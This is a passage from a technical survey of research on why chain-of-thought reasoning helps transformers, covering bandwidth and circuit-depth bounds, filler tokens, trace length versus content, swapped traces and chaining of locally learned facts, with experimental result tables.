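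Looking up the item at a given position is easy, because the suffix gives the position and g can select that one token. Parity is easy too, since one bit can summarise any prefix. Majority needs a longer summary. If 200 bits are split in the middle, the first half can contain from 0 to 100 ones, and for any two of these counts there is a second half that gives a majority with one count but not with the other. The summary must therefore distinguish 101 cases, which takes 7 bits. In general, majority takes about log₂ n bits. Schnabel and colleagues prove that the summary must grow at this rate even if attention can pass on almost n tokens.

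Checking whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links requires much more bandwidth. If the input lists the links before the two points, the summary has to cover every pair the question might name. With m links, a BAPO fails if its prefix bandwidth grows more slowly than m^(1/3) log m and its attention bandwidth grows more slowly than m^(1/3).

Writing intermediate tokens removes the need for growing bandwidth. Schnabel and colleagues show that, with such tokens, a BAPO with a = 2 and b = 3 can solve any problem that a computer can solve. It writes out the contents of a Turing machine's tape after each step, so every new token depends on only a few earlier ones. The number of tokens can be impractically large.

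Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini answered 100 random instances of each problem at each length without reasoning. Most models did well on the easy problems at all lengths, but none beat guessing on the hard ones at length 200. The same contrast appeared in more natural tasks, where models could find the one negative hotel review in a collection much more reliably than they could decide whether most reviews were positive. A baseline model could judge the reviews correctly when given one at a time. Reasoning of about 250 words helped modestly on short inputs. Without a word limit, the reasoning models o3 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens.

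The contrast supports a communication limit, but the experiments do not measure such a limit inside the network, and Schnabel and colleagues do not know what would cause it. The BAPO model is also incomplete, because parity needs just one bit of bandwidth, yet there is evidence that transformers need written steps for it in practice. Majority is the reverse case, easy for a circuit with majority gates but hard for a BAPO, so depth and bandwidth are separate obstacles.

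### How many tokens a hard problem requires

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) use the same model to study how long a reasoning trace must be. They define a problem's token complexity as the smallest number of reasoning tokens that lets a BAPO of fixed bandwidth solve every instance of a given size. They prove lower bounds for three hard problems and give procedures that solve these and a fourth. The table gives orders of growth, without constant factors.

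| Problem | Tokens required | Tokens that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most of n bits are ones | At least n | n log n |
| Whether two of the earlier numbers in a list of n add up, with the last one, to a multiple of a given number | At least n | n |
| Whether a path connects two of n points joined by m one-way links | At least m | n² |
| Where one ends up after following k pointers through a list of n | No bound proved | k |

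Some hard problems, such as the fourth, can be solved with a trace shorter than the input. In that problem, each entry in the list gives the position of the next entry to read, so the model can write one token per jump and ignore the rest of the list.

The proof for the majority problem assumes, for contradiction, that a much shorter trace is enough. The BAPO receives at most b tokens from the prefix for each token it writes, so a short trace can draw on only a small part of a long input. An adversary can find the positions that attention would favour for every possible summary and suffix, and put the same zeros and ones there in every version of the prefix. The remaining positions can still hold 2ᵃ + 1 different numbers of ones. Since a summary of a bits has only 2ᵃ possible values, two of these prefixes must share a summary. The BAPO then writes the same trace and gives the same answer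 for both when they are followed by the same suffix. But some suffix gives a majority with only one of the two prefixes, so one of those answers is wrong.

These lower bounds hold even though the function that reads each side of the line in a BAPO has unlimited computing power. That power also lets a BAPO solve any yes-or-no problem by copying the whole input into its trace, because one side then contains a complete copy wherever the line is drawn. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore required the summary itself to be computable within the same bandwidth limits when they calculated how many tokens suffice.

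Running time gives another lower bound on trace length. A forward pass over n tokens takes roughly n² operations, so if every algorithm for a problem needs t operations, a trace must have at least about t/n² tokens. Otherwise, the transformer would be a faster algorithm. So a transformer cannot solve NP-hard problems, which include many scheduling and routing problems, with traces of polynomial length unless P = NP. For problems in P, the method yields little because researchers have proven hardly any lower bounds on their running time.

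Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first three problems in the table, with input sizes from 5 to 101 and 500 instances per size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning, it was almost always right at every setting, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest instances of the majority and matching problems, but its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75%.

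Linear growth alone is weak evidence for the theory, since any method that works through a list item by item would show it. Two other results are stronger evidence. On easy problems, the models used far fewer tokens, and the number often didn't increase with input length. When the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and limited its visible reasoning to 50 or 100 words, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy on the matching and path problems. With 200 words, it was almost perfect at size 101.

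On the majority task, visible reasoning did not help much. Although the task can be broken into easy steps, GPT-5.2 often refused to count the ones one by one as instructed, or jumped to a wrong total.

### What remains without the content of the chain

The expressivity results concern what some transformer could do with a trace, while He and colleagues ask what a given trained model can still do once the content of its trace is removed. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it as inputs grow. For random rearrangements from A₅, the ceiling is chance, 1/60, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. For a dial with 60 positions, it is 1. If all 120 rearrangements of five cups are allowed, it is 1/60, which is twice chance, because counting the moves that involve an odd number of swaps rules out half of the answers.

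Suppose an experimenter replaces a model's finished trace with text that does not depend on the trace's content, such as the question repeated, and the model then answers in one pass. Writing the replacement and answering are both shallow computations, and a fixed number of shallow computations in a row is still shallow. The accuracy therefore cannot exceed the ceiling for shallow computation, however the model was trained.

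A second theorem, called locality, concerns the finished trace. The model reads the question and the trace and answers in one pass, so some shallow circuit can extract the answer from them at least as accurately as the model does. The trace must therefore already contain any serial work that a single pass cannot do. This does not mean that a person could read the answer in the trace, or that the trace is faithful.

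They also prove that no shallow computation can write such a trace. If a model is right 90% of the time on a task with a ceiling of 10%, the traces of any shallow imitator must differ from the model's by at least 0.8 on average, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

These results make it possible to calculate usable information for the A₅ problem, which the previous section could not do for real questions. A predictor's average loss is at least −log₂ of the average probability it gives to the correct answer. If no shallow circuit answers correctly with probability above 1/60, a shallow circuit's uncertainty about the answer, given the question, remains almost log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits. A correct list of intermediate arrangements reduces this uncertainty to zero, so the trace adds about 5.9 bits of usable information and no Shannon information.

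He and colleagues found that small transformers that had learned to write every arrangement solved problems of all lengths up to 128. When the traces were replaced with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9% (chance is 1.7%). This matches the predicted ceiling, but networks trained in the same way on the dial problem also fell to chance, even though their ceiling is 100%. Replacing the trace in a model that has learned to rely on it can therefore reduce accuracy to chance even when the theorem allows perfect accuracy.

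Networks that never learned to write a trace provide a better test. At 128 moves, they solved the dial problem completely but performed at chance on A₅. On another group with a ceiling of 1, they reached only 25% because they did not learn the shallow solution.

The results for larger models are less closely tied to the theorem. When Qwen3-32B was given the A₅ problem in words and allowed its full trace, it answered 62% of four-move problems correctly. Without the trace, no Qwen3 model exceeded 3% at any length on either the A₅ problem or the dial problem. A network of fixed depth can handle four moves, so something other than the theorem's limit must explain these failures.

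On the competition problems of AIME 2024, replacing the trace with filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 percentage points. On MATH-500, four models lost 52 to 60 points. When the researchers kept only the beginning of each AIME trace, accuracy closely followed the share of problems for which that part already contained the correct answer:

| Share of the trace kept | Accuracy | Correct answer already present |
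|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model seldom completed an unfinished solution without writing out the remaining steps, as one would expect from the locality result. But the ceilings of these benchmarks are unknown, and an unfinished trace may also disrupt a model that could have solved the rest. Shuffling experiments show how hard such drops in accuracy are to interpret. Shuffling a trace's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens was as harmful as erasing the trace. He et al. prove that two models can write identical traces and respond in opposite ways to shuffling, so a drop from shuffling reflects how the model reads the trace rather than what the trace contains.

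### Bits in a token and in a hidden vector

A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens has 2¹⁷ members, so one token carries at most 17 bits. A hidden vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. But a token the model was almost certain to write carries close to 0 bits for a reader who knows the model's probabilities, and a network may not be able to use every bit of a vector reliably.

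The limit of 17 bits per token applies only to what returns from the last layers to the first, because later positions can also read earlier hidden vectors through attention. One token can hold an arrangement of the cups, which takes only 5.9 bits. A 100-digit number takes about 332 bits, so a model would need at least 20 tokens to write it down.

Some models skip this conversion and feed a hidden vector back into the network instead of a token. He and colleagues extend their theorems to such models. If the number of vectors stays fixed while the input grows, the whole computation is still shallow and the same limit applies. A larger capacity per step can change how many steps a task needs, but the number must still grow with the input.

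In the cup example, a model that combines 64 moves in pairs and writes each result as a token needs 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63 tokens. If one vector could hold all the results of a round, six vectors would be enough. The first would contain 32 arrangements, or about 190 bits, a tiny part of its capacity. For 1,024 moves, the model would need 10 vectors instead of 1,023 tokens.

This calculation covers only capacity. Under the BAPO hypothesis, attention can bring only a few items to a position at a time. If that is right, the network could not gather 32 separate results there, and most of the vector's space would be useless for this purpose. Nor has anyone proved that tokens need so many steps. He et al. conjecture that a trace for the A₅ problem must grow at least as fast as n/log n, but they prove only that the number of sequential steps must grow without limit. The data processing inequality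 also applies to continuous vectors, because the model computes them from the question just as it computes tokens.

### Where the bounds stop

The circuit results are asymptotic. For any single input length, a large enough circuit of fixed depth could store the answer to every possible input, so the theorems don't predict the length at which a particular model will fail. Eight layers were enough for about 110 moves, and large language models have many more layers. They may fail only on inputs longer than users ask about, or training may make them fail on much shorter ones.

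Many of the results also concern the worst case. A problem counts as too hard for a class of circuits if every circuit in the class fails on some inputs, which may be rare. He and colleagues give the example of lists of moves, nearly all of which contain at most three moves that change anything. A shallow circuit can pick out those moves and solve nearly every list, although the problem is just as hard in the worst case. Their ceiling avoids this weakness by averaging over a stated distribution of inputs, but they can calculate it only for a few artificial tasks.

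The A₅ results assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which most complexity theorists believe and nobody has proved. The parity result for constant precision doesn't need this assumption, because mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits are only slightly more accurate than random guessing at computing the parity of long random strings. The BAPO bounds don't need an unproved complexity assumption either, but they are theorems about BAPOs, and their relevance to language models depends on the hypothesis that attention has a small effective bandwidth.

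There is also a rival explanation for some of the failures. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that small inaccuracies in attention add up over a long text until the model picks a wrong token. They derive a formula in which accuracy depends on the length c of the task, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which errors can occur. For q = 2 it reduces to

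accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 30, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli fitted the general formula to about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including arithmetic and reversing lists, for two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. The formula mostly fit closely, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. All three models reasoned before answering, so a lack of written steps cannot by itself explain their errors. On this account, a longer trace allows more serial steps but also creates more opportunities for errors in attention.

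## Whether the content of the tokens matters or only their number

A chain of thought puts intermediate results into the text, where later forward passes can read them, and also adds forward passes before the answer. Either effect could explain why reasoning helps. If the benefit comes from reading the results, deleting or altering them should remove it. If the extra passes are enough, meaningless filler of the same length, such as a row of dots, should help just as much.

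Measuring information does not by itself show whether a trace helps through its content or its length. A fixed row of dots has an entropy of 0 bits, so it carries no Shannon information about anything. But it can add usable information if the model family V consists of transformers of a certain size, because the network computes hidden vectors at every dot and the answer can depend on them. This may lower the loss on the correct answer. A useful intermediate result written in the trace would also lower the loss, so researchers have to vary content and length separately.

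### Dots and pause tokens

Early tests went against the explanation that extra tokens help by giving the model more computation. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, cite work in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered immediately. To find out whether the architecture or the training was responsible, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers on a problem that filler tokens (dots) should make easier.

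The problem, called 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. For the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three numbers add up to 10, and so do their second digits. An attention layer compares positions in pairs, but a list of 12 numbers contains 220 triples. The network can split the search among the dots, using each one to add a pair of numbers and, in the next layer, to look for a third number that completes the pair. The last position then only has to check whether any dot has a match.

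On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a model with 34 million parameters was always right when it was given dots. Without dots, its accuracy was 66%, which is close to chance, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On lists of six numbers, the model could learn the task with or without dots.

The model learned to use the dots only under special conditions. Half of its training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written traces that listed the sums of all pairs. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When they used written traces in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as steps in human reasoning usually do, the models did not learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

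Dots cannot replace steps that depend on the results of earlier steps, because a dot is the same token whatever the network has computed. A layer at a later dot can use information from an earlier dot only if a lower layer computed it. Dots therefore make the computation wider but not deeper, and a transformer with polynomially many of them stays within TC⁰.

In *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal, Ji and colleagues add extra computation during pretraining by inserting a special pause token at random places in the training text. The training loss skips every position where the next token is a pause, so the model learns to compute while processing pauses but not to predict them. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) report in *Reading Between the Dots* that this kind of pretraining improved results on several benchmarks, while adding pause tokens only during finetuning gave mixed results.

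### Filler in large models

Some large models now benefit from filler without any special training. Brauer and colleagues placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. One type of question involves sums such as 93 plus the age at which Mozart died. Another gives a chain of equations with meaningless variable names, so the model must calculate every intermediate value from the prompt.

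| Task | Model | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well as filler, as the computation explanation predicts. Filler before the question did not help, which is also consistent with that explanation, because the network cannot process a question before it appears in the input. Scrambled sequences of numbers or letters scored about 10 points lower on the first task, so the filler must at least not disrupt the model. Not all large models benefit from filler. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on a spelling task and not at all on addition.

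The gains do not contradict the limit on serial computation, because the chain of equations has only four steps and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers. When Brauer and colleagues decoded the hidden vectors on this task, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as in a single pass without filler, but spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison covers one task and does not prove that the two methods are different algorithms. Still, it suggests that filler lets the network use more positions for the same computation it does without filler.

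### Longer and shorter versions of the same reasoning

If every extra token helped by adding computation, a wordy trace should beat a concise one with the same content. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested this prediction in three ways.

Wang and Reid began with traces that 25 models had written naturally. Each model answered the same question many times, and they paired a shorter trace with one at least 1.5 times as long. A language model acting as judge confirmed that both followed the same plan. Without this control, longer traces look harmful, because models tend to write more on attempts that are going badly. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the longer traces were on MATH-500, under the original judge and a second one.

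| Models | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

Length therefore made almost no difference for most reasoning models. The distilled models gained a little from longer traces. Some models without reasoning training also gained on the easier GSM8K problems, including Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points. Wang and Reid also had language models label what the extra tokens did, without telling them which answers were correct. Checking a result distinguished the pairs in which the longer trace won from those in which it lost, most clearly in the distilled models, but restating or elaborating a step never did.

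This is good evidence against the idea that any additional token helps. It is weaker evidence against the computation explanation as a whole, because even the shorter trace in each pair is a complete line of reasoning with many forward passes. A check also adds new content, so the traces in each pair share a plan but their content is not identical.

For tighter control, Wang and Reid wrote a concise and a wordy version of each trace, with the same calculations in both. They replaced the numbers with placeholders so that models could not copy the answer, then had four models complete the solutions to problems from eight benchmarks. When a language model checked that the versions were equivalent, models typically scored 1 to 4 points higher with the wordy one. Of the 32 model-benchmark pairs, 25 showed a gain under at least one method of checking, but many of these gains were within the margin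 of error. There were large exceptions in both directions, with OLMo-2-7B gaining 27.6 points on joining letters and Qwen3-30B losing 20.6 on tracking coin flips.

Wang and Reid also tested what they call maximum redaction, which increased the wordy version's advantage by a median factor of 3.24. A concise line such as "6 + 8 = 14" becomes a row of placeholders, while the wordy version still describes someone buying more toys and later giving some away. A model can use that description to redo the calculation with the numbers in the question. Wang and Reid conclude that the benefit comes from the structure of the prose, rather than the numbers or the token count.

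The factor of 3.24 is hard to interpret. It measures how much a gap grew, which can happen simply because the concise version has become useless. The main test had already replaced the numbers, and the further test also sampled answers more randomly, so it is unclear how much of the change came from redaction. Some starting values also differ from the main results. OLMo's gain on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rises from 16.9 to 54.7 points in the further test, but was only about 1 to 3 points in the main test. Wang and Reid call the result a stress test rather than a calibrated effect size.

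In their third test, they took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, had a model rewrite them at several lengths and removed the final step. A trace of about 19 words raised the accuracy of six models by 5 to 73 points over answering directly. Padding this trace with fluent but irrelevant text to about 119 words changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. With a trace of about 139 words of actual reasoning, every model scored 2 to 25 points higher than with the padded one.

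Wang and Reid say that filler recovered none of the benefit of longer reasoning. This is true of five of the six models, but Mistral-7B gained a statistically significant 4.9 points from filler. The filler was also much shorter than their longest traces, which had about 285 words. Even so, content mattered far more than length. Wang and Reid's results probably differ from those of Brauer and colleagues because the padded trace already contained the main steps, which left less for the extra positions to compute. The six models were also much smaller than DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

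### Tokens as stored values

Evidence for the content explanation should also show which tokens the model uses. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, suggest that tokens in a trace work like variables in a program, which store values for later instructions to read. They finetuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to multiply multi-digit numbers and to find the largest-sum path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. In the grid task, the trace records the largest sum reachable at each cell, which depends only on the cells above and to the left.

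The model was almost always right with a trace, but without one it began to struggle when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. Zhu and colleagues then removed the words from the multiplication traces and trained the model on what was left. A line such as "3\*1=3, digit 3, carry 0" became "3\*1 3 0". Accuracy stayed about the same and was sometimes higher.

This is compatible with Wang and Reid's finding that words help, because words can matter in one task and be redundant in another. The multiplication traces all have the same format, so the word "carry" is fully predictable and contributes 0 bits. In a word problem, the phrase "gives away" indicates which operation to use.

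Zhu and colleagues also changed one stored number in a finished trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In one example, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. The model then wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, as the altered carry implies. Across the multiplication problems, the final answer was the one the altered value implied in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or 74%. This rate was considerably higher for the grids.

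A row of dots could not produce this effect, so the model must have used the content. But almost half of the failures were shortcuts, mostly when one of the factors was 0 or 1. When the model multiplied 7,967 by 1,000, for instance, it copied 7,967 and ignored an altered carry in the lines above. It had not used the written digits, even though they looked like steps towards the result.

Besides storing a value, the network must be able to compute the next one in a single pass. When Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring grid values so that each step required up to three times as much work, the model still handled values of one or two digits but almost always failed on larger ones. These experiments cover only one small model and two artificial tasks in which it is easy to tell which tokens hold results.

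### Training on traces from other problems

The strongest evidence against the content explanation comes from models that learned from irrelevant traces. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The correct traces recorded the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm. To make irrelevant traces, they kept each maze and its correct path but swapped in the A\* trace of a different maze.

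A swapped trace carries no information about the path, even for a reader with limited computing power. Yet small models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and far better than those trained on solutions alone. If only content mattered, swapped traces should be useless. Valmeekam and colleagues also finetuned Qwen3-8B, a larger model already pretrained on text. In both experiments summarised below, the training mazes had no loops. The corridor mazes also lack loops but have longer passages, and the cave mazes have open spaces and loops.

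| Model and test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small model, corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Small model, caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, same type as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

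After reinforcement learning, the small model trained on swapped traces still did better on the training type, scoring 99.5% compared with 89.6% for the one trained on correct traces. Mixing swapped and correct traces was worse than using mostly one kind, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness.

They describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with those of the small models, because finetuning on swapped traces greatly improved the model. But finetuning on solutions alone also greatly improved it, and did slightly better than swapped traces on the first two kinds of maze and much better on caves. Swapped traces therefore gave this model no benefit beyond that of training on solutions alone, while correct traces added 21 points on the corridor mazes.

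The Qwen3-8B results also show that a transformer can solve most of these mazes without any trace. The small model's 10% may therefore reflect how hard it is to learn from solutions alone, rather than a need for written steps. Swapped traces could have helped it during training, for example by teaching it how cells in a grid connect, or they could have acted as filler when it answered. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

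*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* repeats the swap with artificial grade-school maths problems, in which researchers can control the number of operations. As that number grows, models trained on swapped traces become much less accurate than models trained on correct ones. The paper suggests that problems with more operations require more serial computation, whereas the unfamiliar mazes change the layout within a grid of fixed size. One would expect this result if swapped traces act like dots, which can add parallel computation but cannot pass a result from one step to the next.

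Extra positions alone can be enough if the network can do the remaining work in parallel, but the content of the tokens is necessary when the work has too many serial steps for one pass.

### Content that a reader cannot interpret

The information a model needs from a token may differ from the word's ordinary meaning. Suppose a model working out the parity of three bits has to record whether x₁ XOR x₂ is 0 or 1. It could do so by writing "so" for 0 and "thus" for 1 in a sentence. Swapping one word for the other would reverse the model's answer, and deleting the word would leave it guessing. A reader who didn't know the code would think the sentence meant the same thing with either word.

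Mutual information is the same whether the model writes digits or code words, because renaming the values of a variable does not change its entropy. Usable information, however, can differ between readers, as it does with encrypted messages. A code word may give the model 1 bit about the answer but give 0 bits to a person who reads it as English. A gain in the model's accuracy therefore does not measure how much a person can learn from the trace.

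*State over Tokens* (2025) makes a similar distinction between reasoning tokens and the reasoning text a reader gets by interpreting those tokens as English. On this view, the tokens preserve the state of a computation from one pass to the next, and their apparent meaning may be a poor guide to that state. In one experiment, for example, Zhu and colleagues replaced the digits of intermediate results with single vectors that no one could read as text, and accuracy on multiplication hardly changed.

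*Position*, from the same research group as the maze experiments, criticises attempts to read human thought into a trace, such as the "aha" moments in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that intermediate tokens can have a readable meaning, but argue that the tokens can improve answers without one.

However, models often use the ordinary meaning of the tokens. When Zhu and colleagues altered a carry, the answer usually changed as the rules of arithmetic require, which would be unlikely if the digit were a private code. In Wang and Reid's test with correct solutions, replacing one step with an incorrect one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. In both cases, the experimenters knew what each step should mean. The maze experiments also allowed such checks, and in about 8% of its responses, the small model trained on correct traces produced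 a valid A\* search but then gave a different path from the one the search had found.

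## What the model learned in training and what the trace adds to it

The limits on depth and bandwidth apply even to a network with the best possible weights. A trained network can also fail well within those limits, because its training text never connected the question with the answer. Written steps can then help by joining facts that the model learned separately. They can also help during training, because a worked solution reveals more about a method than the answer alone.

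### Joining facts learned separately

Prystawski and colleagues argue that reasoning helps because the training data consists of overlapping local clusters of related facts, such as a page about France and one about Paris.

Suppose a model has often seen A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. If A affects C only through B, the model can get from one to the other by adding up over the possible values of B:

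P(C|A) = Σ P(C|B) P(B|A)

The training data contain everything on the right-hand side. Prystawski and colleagues compare three ways of getting such a probability from a trained model:

- In direct prediction, the model predicts the target variable immediately after the observed one.
- In scaffolded generation, the experimenters choose the best intermediate variables. The model samples a value for each in turn and then predicts the target.
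- In free generation, the model also chooses which variables to write, and continues until it reaches the target.

For the second and third methods, they average the prediction over several sampled traces.

Their theorem covers a chain of variables in which each depends directly only on the one before. The training examples contain only neighbouring pairs. The model q minimises the sum of two losses:

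H(p,q) + H(u,q)

The training loss has two terms. The first is the cross-entropy loss on the training data p. The second is the loss on uniformly random sequences u, which pulls every prediction towards a uniform distribution. For neighbouring variables, the loss is lowest when the prediction is a mixture of the true probability and the uniform one. For variables further apart, the training data do not affect the direct prediction, so it is uniform.

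Chaining the learned links gives another mixture, with some weight w between 0 and 1 on the true probability. Its error is 1 − w times that of the direct prediction. Prystawski and colleagues call this advantage the reasoning gap.

For example, let the first of three bits be a fair coin flip, and let each later bit copy the previous one with probability 0.9. If the first bit is 1, the third is also 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A direct prediction falls back to 0.5. If the model has learned each link as 0.85 instead of 0.9, chaining the links gives 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, which reduces the error from 0.32 to 0.075.

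The average loss falls from 1 bit to 0.70 bits, and even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.68 bits. The trace adds no Shannon information, but it lets the model use almost all of the 0.32 bits of information that the first bit carries about the third.

Most of this gain depends on averaging over traces. A single trace contains a definite value for the middle bit, so the model predicts either 0.85 or 0.15, and its average loss is 0.93 bits. In the experiments of Prystawski and colleagues, both kinds of reasoning had larger errors than direct prediction when they used only one or two traces, and smaller errors when they used more than three. One trace is enough in the capital of France example because the intermediate value is nearly certain.

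The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The links must be doubly stochastic, meaning that the probabilities of reaching any given value, summed over all starting values, must also equal one. The copying chain satisfies this condition, but many real relationships would not. The theorem also allows q to be any probability distribution, so it doesn't account for the network's architecture.

The uniform term matters most because, without it, the loss would not depend on predictions for pairs that never appear together, and the theorem could not determine what a direct prediction would be. The fallback to an even guess therefore follows from the assumptions. Prystawski and colleagues report that real transformers tend to fall back to the target's overall frequency instead, and they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't explain why.

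### Models trained on fragments of a network

To test the hypothesis on transformers, Prystawski and colleagues used Bayes nets, which represent how variables directly influence one another. They gave each net 100 binary variables and 100 randomly placed links, favouring strong dependencies. From 100 nets, they selected 10 in which some pairs of distant variables had high mutual information, and they kept 25 of these pairs per net from ever appearing together in training.

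This selection is necessary for a fair test but also favours reasoning. After ten links of the copying chain, the true probability is only 0.55, and chaining the imperfect links gives 0.51. When distant variables barely affect each other, a guess of 0.5 is nearly right, so reasoning can improve on it only slightly.

Each training example listed some variables with their values, such as "X42=1", in random order. In the local condition, an example contained one variable and nearby variables in the net. In the wrongly local condition, the values came from one net but the neighbourhoods came from another, so the variables in an example were often only weakly related. In the fully observed condition, examples contained nearly all 100 variables, but never both members of a held-out pair. The researchers trained a separate transformer with about 33 million parameters for each combination of net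 and condition.

| Training data | Did reasoning improve predictions for held-out pairs? | Free traces that separated the two variables | Squared error of direct prediction on other strongly related pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Yes | 70% | 0.003 to 0.004 |
| Wrongly local | No | 34% | 0.052 to 0.056 |
| Fully observed | Not substantially | 69% | 0.013 |

A trace separates an observed variable from a target if, once the variables in the trace are known, the observed variable gives no further information about the target. The middle bit of the copying chain does this. Models trained on local data wrote separating traces about twice as often as models trained on data with the wrong local structure, although nobody had taught them which variables to choose. Free generation did about as well as the scaffolds the researchers chose, while irrelevant intermediate variables did not help.

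However, separation alone doesn't help. The fully observed models wrote separating traces just as often, probably because they wrote so many variables, but gained little. The last column shows that direct prediction was nearly perfect for related pairs that could appear together in local training data. A written step can help only when the model has learned the links but hasn't learned the connection directly.

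The direct predictions on held-out pairs fit the theory less well. The wrongly local models predicted values close to the overall frequencies, with a mean squared difference of 0.02 to 0.03, roughly as expected if they had fallen back on those frequencies. For the local models the difference was about 0.12, nearly as large as with reasoning. These models had apparently inferred something about pairs they had never seen together, even in a single pass, so the theorem's sharp contrast between learned neighbours and guesses based on overall frequencies is too simple.

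Local data also made learning faster. With free generation, models trained on local data reached their final accuracy after about 200 million tokens. Another model, trained on all the variables, including the held-out pairs, needed about 650 million tokens to predict equally well without reasoning. So reasoning can replace some training, but each answer then takes more computation.

In these experiments, the trace helps because it lets the model use links already stored in its weights one after another, which it had not learned to do in a single pass. The artificial nets show this clearly because the researchers controlled every training example. It is harder to tell whether this explains much of the benefit in large models, because their training text also contains worked solutions, and Prystawski and colleagues consider their results most relevant to models that reason without examples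 in the prompt.

### Does the order of the steps matter?

If a trace works by supplying intermediate facts, a model should be able to use them in almost any order once they are written down. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) tests this. One model wrote a complete trace, the researchers rearranged it, and a model then answered the question with the rearranged text in its context. The accuracies below are for one pair of models on 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

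| Text supplied with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Reasoning with all words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Reasoning cut into three-word pieces and shuffled | 78.3% |
| Reasoning with its sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Original reasoning | 84.2% |

Shuffled words kept 57% of the benefit, and three-word pieces kept 83%. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of multiple-choice questions and in all eight combinations of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. It also held for open-ended mathematics, although the pieces sometimes had to be slightly longer.

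Wang and Wei tested several simpler explanations. Removing sentences that stated the answer made almost no difference. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only about 6% to 8% of the time. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit. They conclude that fixed reasoning helps mainly through its words and the short phrases they form, and call this "local co-occurrence activation".

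Prystawski and colleagues use "local" to describe which facts appear together in the training data, while Wang and Wei use it to describe which words are next to each other in the trace. Wang and Wei did not examine the training data, so they can't tell whether the model often saw the helpful phrases there. A more direct test would compare phrases that are common in a known training corpus with equally informative rare ones.

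Their results are still compatible with chaining. The variables in the Bayes nets already came in random order, and a value for the middle variable is just as useful wherever it appears, so shuffling sentences should do little harm. Shuffling single words can separate a variable such as "X42" from its value, "1", but shuffling short phrases can keep them together.

The experiment doesn't show how much order matters while the model is writing. The first model wrote its reasoning in the original order, using earlier steps to produce later ones, and the researchers shuffled the text only after it contained the results. Those results can still be useful in shuffled order, even if nobody could have done the calculation in that order.

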